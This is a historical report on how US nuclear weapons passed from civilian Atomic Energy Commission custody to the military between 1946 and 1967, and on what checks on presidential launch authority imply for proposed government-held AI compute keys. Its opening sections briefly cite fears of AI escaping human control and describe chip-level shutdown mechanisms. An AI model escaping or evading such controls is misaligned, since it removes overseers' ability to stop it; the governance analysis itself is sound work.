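# Civilian custody of nuclear weapons, checks on presidential launch authority, and what they imply for a government-held AI compute key

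## Who holds a weapon, who may order its use, and what a compute key is

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules and devices through which a government guards its nuclear weapons, decides whether to use them, and carries out the decision. In the United States, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the weapons from the Army's wartime bomb project at the start of 1947. Over the next two decades, custody passed to the armed forces, and engineers fitted coded locks to some of the weapons. The president kept the right to order their use and needs nobody's consent to exercise it, an arrangement known as sole authority.

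Some researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have recently proposed locks for the computer chips that train and run AI systems, with governments among the keyholders, and they cite nuclear locks as a precedent. How far the precedent helps them depends on what the nuclear checks did and whom they constrained. That is hard to judge without a few distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "the button".

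### The institutions

The president is commander in chief, and the Congressional Research Service, which writes analyses for members of Congress, treats sole authority over nuclear use as inherent in that constitutional role. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five full-time civilians, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to develop, make and hold atomic weapons. The Defense Department grew out of a 1947 law that put the Army, Navy and Air Force under one civilian secretary. It now also uses the name Department of War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the country's most senior military officers. Their chairman advises the president on nuclear use but is outside the chain of command for a launch. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (the Joint Committee) oversaw the US nuclear program for Congress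 from 1946 to 1977.

### Custody, use authority and technical control

Custody means physically possessing and guarding a weapon or its components. On 13 July 1945, near Alamogordo, New Mexico, an Army general signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test bomb. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) treats that receipt as the first transfer of an atomic weapon's nuclear parts, from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army. Three years later, when the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were disputing who should hold the stockpile, the military's liaison committee to the Commission divided custody into six duties, none of which involved deciding whether to use a weapon. The custodian was to account for the weapons and their parts, protect them in storage, inspect them, repair them where it could, and make them available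 for training troops and for scientific study.

Use authority is the right to order the use of a nuclear weapon. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on the documentary website President and the Bomb, points out that the Act, often cited as the legal source of the president's launch authority, contains nothing about use. It lets the president direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, which is a power over custody. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military had custody of nearly the whole arsenal but still could not use a weapon without the president's authority. A president can give that authority at the time or in advance. Predelegation is advance permission for named commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies.

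Technical control is the ability to make the weapon work. It may depend on a code, a key, a removable part or a trained crew. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a person who holds the weapon but not the code lacks technical control.

Suppose that a bomb with such a lock sits in a bunker at an overseas air base. The sergeant who guards the bunker has custody, but he does not know the code and has no right to order the bomb's use. An officer at a separate headquarters keeps the codes, which gives her technical control, but she has no bomb and may release a code only on a valid order. The president, who is somewhere else, has use authority. A thief who steals the bomb gains only custody, and a clerk who copies the code gains technical control but cannot use it without the bomb.

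Real arrangements were sometimes messier than this. In January 1969, National Guard units, which belonged to the states, manned more than half of the active air defense units in the continental United States. Some operated the Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile with a nuclear warhead. According to the Defense Department's history, these crews served under the operational control of the joint US-Canadian air defense command but could not have custody of the warheads because they were not Defense Department employees. A separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. Neither group had the right to decide on its own to use the weapon.

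### Always and never

A nuclear control system must ensure that the weapons always work when an authorized person orders their use and never go off otherwise. Peter Feaver, a Duke University political scientist who had studied American civil-military relations for some thirty years, called this the always/never dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

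The case for "always" rests on deterrence. If an adversary believes that a well-designed first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a reason to strike first and early in a crisis. There is also little time to respond, since a long-range missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. So the government spends heavily on communications that would survive an attack, and it trains every level of command to act on an order under any conditions.

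"Never" covers both accidents and misuse, which call for different safeguards. American weapons carry sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon goes through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and change of altitude that a real delivery would produce, so a dropped bomb stays inert. Authentication procedures guard against misuse by establishing that an order really comes from the top of the chain of command, and some weapons also have PALs.

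Most measures that help meet one demand interfere with the other. Predelegation makes it harder for an enemy to paralyze the arsenal by killing the president, but it also increases the number of people who might use a weapon by mistake or in the confusion of battle. A lock keeps a thief from using a weapon, but it also keeps a unit under attack from using it if the code cannot get through. Feaver distinguishes designs that "fail impotent" from designs that fail safe. He thinks the problem has no solution, only a balance that shifts as technology and enemies change.

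He also divides the means of control into hardware, software and "wetware." Hardware is the device, such as the PAL itself. Software, in his usage, means the rules around the device, such as who holds the codes and who may send them out. Wetware is the people. He considers people the most important, then rules, then devices, because the more tightly a headquarters restricts its subordinates, the stronger their incentive to find a way around the controls that headquarters does not know about. By his account, reviews of the system found faulty rules and habits more often than faulty equipment. This is one scholar's summary of a subject whose details are secret, and he warned the senators that outsiders can hardly assess some of the crucial ones. Still, it is a good reason not to infer how a control system behaves from its hardware alone.

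American officials also wanted civilians to be in charge of these weapons. According to the Defense Department, the 1946 Act was based partly on the view that so powerful a force belonged in civilian hands directly responsible to the president. Civilian control in this sense restrains generals but not the president, who is the top civilian.

### Unauthorized use and improper orders

Unauthorized use is use by someone without a valid order, such as a rogue officer, a thief or an ally's forces. An improper order is an authentic order from the president that others judge unlawful or irrational. A control system should prevent both, but a system that is good at preventing one may not be good at preventing the other.

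Catching unauthorized use and catching an improper order require different knowledge. To catch unauthorized use, the people in the system need to know whether the order came from someone entitled to give it, and a code can establish that. With an improper order, they already know who gave it and need to know whether it is lawful or sane, which no code can establish. A PAL unlocks when the right code is entered, whatever the reasons of the person who released the code. The two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to act together at a weapon or launch post, will stop a single officer who has lost his mind, but it is satisfied when two officers comply with an authentic order. Even the president's personal codes, which he would read out to military officials before ordering a launch, establish only his identity, not whether his judgment is sound.

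Conversely, a law requiring Congress to approve the first use of nuclear weapons would be aimed at improper orders and would do nothing about a stolen bomb.

The American system relies mainly on people to guard against an improper order. Formally, according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order, and his senior commanders must transmit it and carry it out. But Robert Kehler, a retired general who once ran the command in charge of US nuclear forces, has said that members of the military are bound "to follow orders provided they are legal and have come from competent authority." Authentication procedures test whether an order comes from competent authority. Officers and their lawyers must judge whether it is legal, and they would have very little time to do so. The Service expects that doubts about legality are more likely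 to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Feaver left open whether officers would recognize a valid, authenticated order as also being legal. He added that engineers could have taken human beings out of the launch sequence decades ago, and that every generation of leaders had thought this foolhardy.

Any stronger check carries a risk. An order is defined as improper when others judge it so, so someone must have the authority to judge. That person can be wrong or have ambitions of their own, and a general who blocks a lawful order for either reason does not make the system safer.

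### The compute key

Compute means the specialized chips and data centers that train and run AI systems. A compute key is a cryptographic approval without which a set of those chips will not run a given large job. The fullest early description is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which describes a hypothetical scheme for dividing the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The chips would start work only once every party had signed. A looser version, called threshold or k-of-n approval, requires signatures from at least k of the n keyholders, such as three out of five. These proposals focus on compute because the most capable systems need thousands of chips in large buildings, and a government can find and withhold chips far more easily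 than data or algorithms. People who want a government to hold a key usually fear AI that escapes human control. For example, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would halt training if a model passed a set capability threshold. Others worry about untrusted buyers, or want an alternative to shutting down a dangerous AI system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue that neither federal nor state officials could now order such a shutdown swiftly within the law. No one has built a shared key of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, found no prototype and rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility classes.

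In the terms used above, a compute key is a form of technical control. Custody of the chips would ordinarily stay with the companies that own the data centers, and the right to order a stop would have to come from law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would give the government that right but leave technical control with the companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, and would require companies to keep the ability to do it. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

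Sastry and colleagues offer PALs as the precedent for their shared switch, and Ansari likens it to the two-person rule. Both are checks on unauthorized use. A government-held key might well stop a reckless company or a thief with a warehouse of chips, as a PAL stops a thief with a bomb. It is much less clear that the key would stop the head of that government, who could approve a dangerous project of his own or refuse approval to everyone else's. Sastry and colleagues note that shared control makes it harder for anyone to act alone but also gives great power to each party that can veto.

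The question is whether a government-held compute key could be kept out of a single leader's sole control, and what some eighty years of American nuclear practice can contribute to an answer. For each check in that record, this report examines whom it was meant to stop and who could overrule it. The report starts with the custody documents of 1946 to 1967, which record who held the weapons and on whose orders they changed hands. It then covers the engineering of the locks and the law and procedure of the president's sole authority, including the bills to limit it. It also covers agreements with allies, some of which gave a second government a key or a right to be consulted, and the arrangements of other nuclear states. The episodes in which officials questioned or resisted a president, the best known involving Defense Secretary James Schlesinger in 1974, come closest to testing the system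 against an improper order, but the sources for them are the weakest. The designs for AI chips come after the nuclear evidence because so far they exist mainly on paper.

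## Civilian custody under the Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1950

### From the May-Johnson bill to the McMahon bill

Civilian custody grew out of a dispute over how much of the wartime bomb project the Army would keep. In autumn 1945, Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped draft. According to the Department of Defense's custody history, the bill would have let serving officers sit on a part-time board governing atomic energy and hold its two full-time executive posts. Scientists from the wartime project argued that this gave the military too much power, as President and the Bomb recounts, and late that year President Harry Truman withdrew his support.

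In December Brien McMahon, a Connecticut senator who chaired the Senate's special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute that put full-time civilian commissioners in charge. General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the wartime project, opposed it. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he thought it had weak security provisions and too little military presence, and he expected a part-time board to attract more eminent people. He also objected to civilians, rather than the armed forces, holding the weapons. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

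Byron Miller described the motives of supporters of civilian control in a 1948 law review article, which the Defense Department's historians quote. Some saw a plain choice between war and peace, and others feared that "brass hats" would misuse the bomb. Many scientists expected arbitrary decisions from officers who did not understand their work, and a few people thought military training made men too unresponsive to the public. Miller did not list fear of a rash president.

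An amendment by Senator Arthur Vandenberg gave the armed forces a formal role in the program. It created the Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on military matters, including the manufacture, use and storage of bombs. If the committee thought a commission decision was harmful to the services' responsibilities, the secretary of war or of the navy could take the dispute to the president, "whose decision shall be final."

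### The removal clause and the delivery clause

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the commissioners some protection from the president. He appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." A list of grounds like this ordinarily means that a president may not dismiss someone merely for disagreeing with him, as he may dismiss a cabinet secretary. The act listed no grounds for removing the commission's general manager, whom the president also appointed.

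Section 6 of the Act gave the president broad power to order deliveries. Whenever he chose, he could direct the commission to give the armed forces weapons or fissionable materials, in whatever quantities he specified, for any use he considered necessary to national defense. The Act did not require a vote of the commissioners, a waiting period or notice to Congress. The commission also needed his express consent, renewed at least once a year, to make bombs.

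Suppose a president had ordered ten bombs delivered to the Air Force and the commissioners had thought the order reckless. They could have argued with him, resigned, or complained to the Joint Committee. If they had refused, they would have been disobeying a direction that the Act entitled him to give. He could plausibly have called that neglect of duty, and their protection from removal would then not have applied. The commissioners do not appear to have refused such a direction in these years, so nobody tested the argument. But the Defense Department's general counsel read the delivery clause in much the same way in April 1950, when he advised that the president could direct the transfer of bombs or their parts and that no law prevented the department from receiving them.

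A president could also have waited for the first commissioners' terms to end, which the Act as passed set for August 1948, two years after enactment.

The removal clause still let a commissioner oppose the secretary of defense, or the president, in a meeting without losing his post the next day. That made the commission a more independent adviser than a cabinet department, but the commission had no veto, since the delivery clause let the president overrule it on custody with a single order.

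### Eleven civilians and five hundred soldiers

The handover began on 26 October 1946, the day Truman named the five commissioners. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's own early account, they met that day with Groves, Army Chief of Staff Dwight Eisenhower and the secretary of war, who offered his department's full cooperation. The stockpile passed to the commission in the last weeks of 1946.

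The stockpile that passed to the commission was small, about 13 bombs when the commissioners briefed Truman on 3 April 1947. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, told him the number aloud because the written report left it blank. None of the bombs were assembled, and the government had no teams competent to assemble them. The Defense Department's historians write that Truman was shocked.

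An atomic bomb of this period was a kit of parts. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes a case nearly the size of a small airplane, filled with precision instruments, electronics, cast high explosives and a core of fissionable material. Much of the work on these parts took place at Sandia Base, a military post on the edge of Albuquerque, New Mexico, where engineers from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory worked alongside Army officers who were learning to assemble bombs. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the military's own atomic weapons organization, operated there under Groves. Storage later spread to three permanent sites, called Able, Baker and Charlie.

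It was unclear from the start who was in charge at Sandia. An Army colonel, Gilbert Dorland, was personally responsible for the weapon materials. He took orders about them from the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, but his military superior was the general commanding the base, who reported to Groves. In the summer of 1947 the commission wanted its own manager, Carroll Tyler, to take over responsibility for the stockpile. Groves pointed out that Tyler could not really do so unless he also commanded the troops guarding it. The two sides settled on a joint directive. Hewlett and Duncan judge that it worked, though the commission had to give up its claim to full authority over custody. Groves meanwhile told his officers that the commission's fumbling would soon return weapons work to the military.

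By 1950, according to the Department of Defense, Site Baker had eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel, including two assembly teams of 77 men each, 140 to 150 other technical and administrative staff, and about 200 guards. Under a 1949 agreement, military personnel inspected, maintained, converted and retired weapons on the commission's behalf, and the other storage sites followed the same pattern. The commission did not have enough staff to do this work alone and did not plan to hire more.

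The commission's custody therefore meant keeping the accounts, supervising the work and deciding who had access. The eleven civilians at Site Baker could not have stopped the Army from taking the bombs. They relied on the soldiers' willingness to obey the law and the president, and could not have used those soldiers to keep a weapon from the president.

### How a wartime transfer would have worked

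In the spring of 1948, after a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and Soviet interference with trains to Berlin, both sides worked on a plan for moving the weapons in an emergency. General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves at the special weapons project, suggested recalling civilians who had assembled bombs during the war. Wilson flew to Sandia in early April and spent a week working on delivery plans with the base commander, who agreed to press for assembly buildings at suitable airfields. Wilson returned convinced that there would be "absolutely no delay."

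A transfer would have gone roughly as follows. The president would direct the commission to deliver weapons, and a message would go to Sandia. The commission's custodians would then release the components to military teams, who would assemble the bombs for the Air Force to load. Lilienthal said in June that, in tests, the president's message took no more than thirty minutes to reach Sandia. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, seemed unaware of the procedure.

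Moving a bomb overseas would have delayed its use far more than transferring custody to the military. In September 1948, officials told Truman that facilities for storing bombs in Britain would save ten days in an emergency, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). The two problems were connected, since Lilienthal had conceded that the commission could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

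### The military's request

The Military Liaison Committee had formally asked for the weapons in November 1947, arguing that the services could be ready to use the bombs only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons." Lilienthal answered that the commission held them under the executive order that had carried out the 1946 Act, so only the president could change the arrangement. Eisenhower was lukewarm about forcing the issue. The commission asked its scientists, and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were still closer to laboratory devices than to factory products and that he doubted the armed forces had the people to maintain them.

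The two sides argued over custody in New Mexico in late May 1948. Bradbury said that recent tests in the Pacific had made nearly every component obsolete, so any weapons handed over would soon have to come back for rebuilding. He added that his staff found things to improve through routine inspection. Nichols replied that each weapon had to be under a single military command in an emergency, and that men could rely on a weapon in battle only if they had handled, assembled and repaired it themselves. In his written version, he added that when "two masters" control one function, people may fail to act because they are unsure who is responsible.

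Donald Carpenter, an arms company executive who had just become the liaison committee's chairman, thought the two sides could compromise by giving the military the weapons while the scientists kept access to them. The commission's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, considered only technical questions. Most of them seemed to believe that the military could learn to do the inspections in time, and they suggested transferring part of the stockpile. This weakened the commission's technical case, and the commissioners relied increasingly on principle. On 18 June they refused to make a joint recommendation with the military to the president. Six days later the Soviet Union cut the last ground links between Berlin and West Germany. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

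James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, took the request to the White House on 21 July. He wanted an executive order giving the armed forces the entire stockpile, and the Joint Chiefs and all three service secretaries supported him. Wellerstein writes that Forrestal argued in his letter that divided control carried an "unreasonable risk of mistake, confusion, and failure to act" in a surprise attack, and that crews needed constant contact with the weapon to trust it. Forrestal also argued that the military could disperse the bombs to keep them close at hand in case the president approved their use, and that the experience of handling them would help the designers. He did not ask the president to give up the decision to use a bomb.

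Lilienthal had arranged for Forrestal's side to speak first. Carpenter read a long letter aloud until Truman told him, "I can read." Lilienthal then spoke informally, mentioning the technical problems but focusing on policy. He argued that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because its use had the widest diplomatic consequences, and that the Act had settled how civilian and military authority over it should relate to the president. He left the decision to Truman, who, he said, had thought about it more than any other living man.

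The military's rebuttal went badly. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the services to salesmen who learn from customers what is wrong with a product. Royall complained that 98 percent of the atomic energy money went to weapons and that this made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Truman postponed his decision.

Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused. He announced it on 24 July in a statement accompanying the commission's semiannual report to Congress, without sending Forrestal an advance copy. In the statement (Truman Library, 1948), he counted "the custody of atomic weapons," along with research and development, among "the proper functions of the civil authorities." He also said that Congress had recognized the president's grave responsibility for the bomb's use in an emergency, although the Act contains nothing about use. In a formal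 letter that reached Forrestal on 6 August, Truman cited public policy, the close relation between custody and weapon research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation. He had already told Forrestal that he might reconsider the question after the autumn elections.

### Diaries and official papers

The most quoted words from the 21 July meeting come from Lilienthal's diary. Wellerstein reproduces the entry, in which Truman says, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Truman went on to say that the bomb killed women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. The National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), a short memorandum dated the next day, does not include this remark. In it, Truman says only that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed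 to keep it.

The two accounts are compatible, since the memorandum is a summary and Lilienthal was writing at length that evening. But he had just had a very good day and shared the feelings he reported in Truman, which may have affected his account. He and another participant had also interpreted an earlier meeting differently. On 11 March, Truman had called in Lilienthal and Nichols and told them to stop squabbling. Lilienthal came away believing that the president's main point was civilian control, while Nichols thought it was closer cooperation, which to him meant giving the weapons to the military.

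The official histories do not provide a fully independent check. Hewlett and Duncan had complete access to the commission's files, but they also cite Lilienthal's published journals and Forrestal's diaries, so their version of the meeting may owe something to Lilienthal's. They write in their preface that the commission never made them alter an interpretation and removed only classified information, including the specific numbers in debates over how many weapons to build. But according to *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, President and the Bomb's entry on an earlier volume in the series, Hewlett himself said that commission officials could modify his histories. The Department of Defense's custody history is heavily redacted, and its compilers explained that many of the people involved were no longer available to interview.

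Papers like these are good evidence of who asked for the weapons, when, and with what arguments, and of how many people worked at a storage site. They are much weaker evidence of motive. Truman's August letter gives the reasons he was willing to put on file with a secretary he had just overruled. Lilienthal's diary comes closer to what Truman felt, but Lilienthal wanted Truman to feel that way, which may have biased his account.

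### Whom the commission served

In 1948 Lilienthal was mostly defending a position that Truman already held, not restraining a president who wanted the weapons moved. On the morning of 30 June, three weeks before the White House meeting, Truman's aide Clark Clifford let Lilienthal know that the president was determined to keep custody civilian. The budget director, James Webb, also opposed the transfer and reported that the secretary of state did too. Lilienthal may have helped to persuade Truman. According to Wellerstein, Truman told the commissioners in the spring that the military perhaps had a point, but by July he had come down firmly on the other side.

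Wellerstein argues that the commission suited Truman, who did not trust the military with the bomb and hoped never to use it again. In May 1948, when Lilienthal assured him that the commission had no wish to use the weapons, Truman replied, "That's why I believe in a civilian Commission." Much of the evidence for Truman's feelings comes from Lilienthal's diary, but a complaint Royall made to the National Security Council that same month also supports Wellerstein. Royall said the government had no settled rule on who could order an atomic attack, and suggested that perhaps the Joint Chiefs could authorize one. Until a policy paper that September reserved the decision to the president, keeping the bombs out of military hands was Truman's surest way to prevent anyone from using one without his approval.

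Distrust was probably not Truman's only reason for keeping the weapons with the commission. He offered to reconsider after the election, which suggests that he also had politics in mind, and in September he told military leaders that he would order the bomb's use if necessary. He had also publicly endorsed civilian control, which was popular with the scientists whose help the program needed. Preserving his own control over the weapons' use was most likely one of his strongest reasons. If so, the commission extended the president's control over the armed forces and did little to limit the president himself.

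The military kept preparing to take custody after the refusal. On the day of the announcement, Carpenter drafted instructions to speed up emergency transfers, and the service chiefs ordered the special weapons project to train enough people to take full custody whenever the president allowed it. By 1950 the project had about 1,500 trained personnel, and the commission's argument that soldiers could not look after the bombs had lost its force. The commission kept custody until the president changed his mind. In April 1951 Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, heard that the Joint Chiefs had asked for some complete weapons, and when he got to the White House he learned that Truman had already decided to hand them over.

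## How custody passed to the military, 1950–1967

### Bombs in two parts

When Truman gave the armed forces complete nuclear weapons in April 1951, they already held the non-nuclear parts of well over a hundred bombs. The nuclear core of a bomb then sat in a removable capsule, and the rest of the weapon could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a study for the Defense Department, consider this design the key to the custody dispute because it let officials divide the question and settle it gradually.

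In March 1950 the commission itself proposed giving the Defense Department custody of the whole stock of non-nuclear components, which military teams were already maintaining. On 14 June Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 non-nuclear assemblies for the Mark 4 bomb, so that assembly crews could practice for days at a time on bombs in stockpile condition.

North Korea invaded the South eleven days later. The Joint Chiefs asked to store non-nuclear components in England so that, in an emergency, fast aircraft would have to carry only the capsules across the Atlantic. Robert LeBaron, who by then chaired the Military Liaison Committee, persuaded the commissioners to take the request to the president. Dean and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson did so the next day, and Truman agreed. The Department of Defense's historians date LeBaron's meeting with the commissioners to 10 June, but that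 cannot be right if the war prompted it, and July is more likely. By the end of July, 89 sets of components were in Britain. Truman then approved more sets for Guam and for an aircraft carrier. The commission agreed to the move to Britain but kept every capsule in the United States.

The commission had become less protective of its custody, even of the capsules, than it was under Lilienthal. In March 1951 its chairman told the liaison committee that commission custody was an empty idea, since the military already did so much of the work. The next month the commission and the liaison committee proposed giving the military enough capsules to match its non-nuclear sets. The Joint Chiefs rejected the proposal as untimely without explaining why.

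The Joint Chiefs had meanwhile asked Truman directly for a much smaller number. According to *AEC and control of nuclear weapons*, a history by Y-12, the government's weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Truman received Dean at the White House on 6 April and described a build-up of Chinese and Soviet forces near Korea. The fear was that these forces would drive the Americans out of Korea. Truman had approved the transfer of nine complete bombs. He assigned them to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, as his personal representative for custody, and they reached Guam in late June. Dean left with the impression that the president would bring the commission and the State Department into any discussion of using the bombs. Dean could not have stopped the transfer, which rested on the delivery clause of the 1946 Act.

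Y-12's account describes that day as the return of the weapons to military control. That is true as a matter of principle, but nine bombs were about 2 percent of the stockpile.

### The 1952 formula

In December 1951 the Joint Chiefs told the secretary of defense that divided responsibility for the stockpile was harming the country, and that the services needed enough bombs in their own custody to be ready for war. Truman referred the matter to a special committee of the National Security Council, and on 10 September 1952 he approved its paper, "Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons." The paper gave the Defense Department custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States. Inside the country, the department would hold as many as it needed "to assure operational flexibility and military readiness," and the Atomic Energy Commission would keep the rest. A separate clause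 reserved for the president the decision to use a weapon.

The formula set no number of weapons. The armed forces judged what readiness required, so the commission kept whatever weapons they did not request, subject to the president's approval of each request.

The Defense Department soon tried to go further. The secretary and the Joint Chiefs drafted a proposal for an executive order that would give the military the entire stockpile and leave the commission responsible for quality control and major modifications. After consulting the secretary of state and the commission's chairman, the secretary dropped the plan as inadvisable for the time being. The department's historians do not record who objected. The commission's opinion probably mattered, because the department wanted its support before going to the president. But influence over the timing of a request is much weaker than a veto over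 an order.

### Eisenhower's dispersals

On 20 June 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower, with the agreement of the secretary of state and the commission's chairman, approved sending capsules to join the non-nuclear assemblies overseas. At first he limited this to places where the United States needed no other government's permission, which in practice meant Guam and aircraft carriers. The department obtained authority to keep complete weapons in Britain and French Morocco the following spring, and in West Germany in June 1954.

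Officials also worried about how quickly the commission could release the bombs stored in the United States. In March 1953 the commission estimated that an order would reach the storage plant twelve minutes after the president acted. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that it had assumed ideal conditions and ignored the difficulty of reaching many people at scattered sites in an emergency. He wanted the military to have every finished weapon. Wainstein and colleagues observe that Forrestal had made the same arguments in 1948, but that by 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them.

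The large change came with a plan to store weapons at operating bases inside the United States. In September 1954 the Joint Chiefs asked for storage at 22 sites for the strategic bombers, with more to follow for air defense and antisubmarine forces. They did not ask for custody, but when Defense Secretary Charles Wilson took the plan to the president, he said that transferring custody would be desirable if the weapons went to the bases. Wilson acknowledged that the public, allied governments and the Soviet Union might react badly to military custody of so many weapons. He thought this did not justify lower readiness, and he suggested scheduling the deliveries to soften the effect.

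Eisenhower approved the plan on 1 December. He wrote that he would direct the number of weapons for each transfer himself, "in separate actions from time to time." Wilson then told the Joint Chiefs that only components beyond the current schedule would need further presidential approval. The Department of Defense's historians noticed this difference but found no sign that it had caused controversy.

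Censors removed most of the weapon counts from the department's history. Wainstein and colleagues used an earlier version of it and give the number of weapons held by the commission and by the military each year. Their count for the military is zero from 1947 through 1950. The years below end on 30 June, and the percentages are the military's share of the total.

| Fiscal year | Commission | Military | Military share |
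|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

These figures evidently leave out non-nuclear assemblies, since the military already had many of those overseas when its count was nine. The last row conflicts with the Defense Department's history, which puts the military's share at about 82 percent after the 1959 transfer. The higher figure may include all the weapons the president had authorized for transfer, and the lower one only those transferred by June, but neither source explains the difference.

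The military's share of the stockpile rose between 1957 and 1959 mainly because the stockpile doubled while the commission's holdings grew only slightly. The military's holdings nearly quadrupled.

### Split custody

In August 1955 Eisenhower approved the next year's dispersals but kept weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, in the commission's custody even at military bases. The commission therefore had to station its own people at bomber bases and aboard ships.

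Under rules the two agencies agreed to that September, the capsules for these weapons stayed in commission-controlled structures or traveled with a commission custodian. Nobody could insert a capsule in a high-yield weapon unless the custodian approved and was present. On paper, this was the strongest check the commission ever had over weapons in the field, since one civilian could keep a bomber crew from arming its bomb. But he lost this power as soon as the president ordered an emergency transfer, and he depended largely on military communications for messages from his own headquarters. A senior commander who judged that an emergency existed could also have the bombs loaded without their capsules.

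In April 1956, Wilson asked the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, to change the custody arrangement. His main example was that crews had to put the capsule into a device inside the bomb before they loaded the bomb on the aircraft. If a base commander expected an attack and sent his bombers away to save them, they would leave without capsules and have to land again before they could strike. Wilson also complained that a civilian aboard a warship, "however well disguised by a cover plan," could reveal to an enemy what the ship carried. He thought the arrangement served no real purpose, but he did not press to end it because he understood that the commission felt strongly about keeping it.

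The commission kept formal custody but gave up most of its practical control. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in transferring weapons, so on 4 April 1956 Eisenhower approved automatic transfer in an emergency. If the head of continental air defense or another top commander declared a defense emergency, every finished weapon in the commission's custody would pass to the military. The custodians would receive notice through military channels and release the weapons without waiting for specific approval from the president. The same authorization gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against air attack, an early case of predelegation.

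In June 1956 the commission agreed to withdraw its civilians from ships, aircraft and other vehicles and have military officers act as custodians on its behalf. By February 1957, at Eisenhower's direction, officers were doing so at every dispersed site. The captain of an ammunition ship or the commander of a bomber base was now directly responsible to the commission for bombs that his own service would use. If a war plan called for those bombs, the officer with the power to withhold them might also be the one who wanted to use them.

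Split custody ended in 1959. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, had proposed ending it to the commission several times during 1958, and the department obtained the commission's consent before asking the president. Eisenhower approved the change on 3 January, and the commission then informed the Joint Committee. On 26 February Eisenhower ordered the transfer of all dispersed high-yield weapons to the department, leaving the commission with only a reserve held for the Joint Chiefs at storage sites in the United States.

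A new agreement in March 1960 removed field commanders' power to trigger an automatic transfer of that reserve. Only the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority could order a transfer, after a declared emergency, and the order had to include a code word that the commission had given its custodians in advance. A custodian could therefore refuse a local commander who acted on his own, but he had no grounds to refuse an authentic order from Washington.

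### The last weapons

Transferring the small remainder took several more years. President John F. Kennedy's first dispersal program kept part of the reserve in the commission's custody. Under the program for 1965 and 1966, the commission was to keep 1,800 weapons, about 6 percent of the stockpile, but up to 400 of those could go to the military to replace weapons it sent back for testing and modernization.

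On 11 July 1966 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, proposing that the military take custody of every finished weapon. The commission was storing its share at eight military sites, where its staff duplicated work that soldiers were already doing, and the transfer would save it 36 positions and $293,000 a year. The Defense Department accepted the proposal but wanted to revise the underlying agreement first. The longest argument was over whether the letter to the president should summarize the commission's remaining responsibilities for the weapons. The commission wanted a summary, but the department feared that it would turn the commission's interpretation of those responsibilities into dogma.

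Seaborg sent the agreed letter on 30 January 1967. On 10 February President Lyndon Johnson directed the commission to deliver the weapons. Seaborg signed the new agreement carrying out the order on 10 March, and Vance signed it on 20 March. Accounts that give 1959 as the end of civilian custody refer to the dispersed weapons, the ones a crew could have used at short notice. The commission went on building and modifying weapons and checking their quality.

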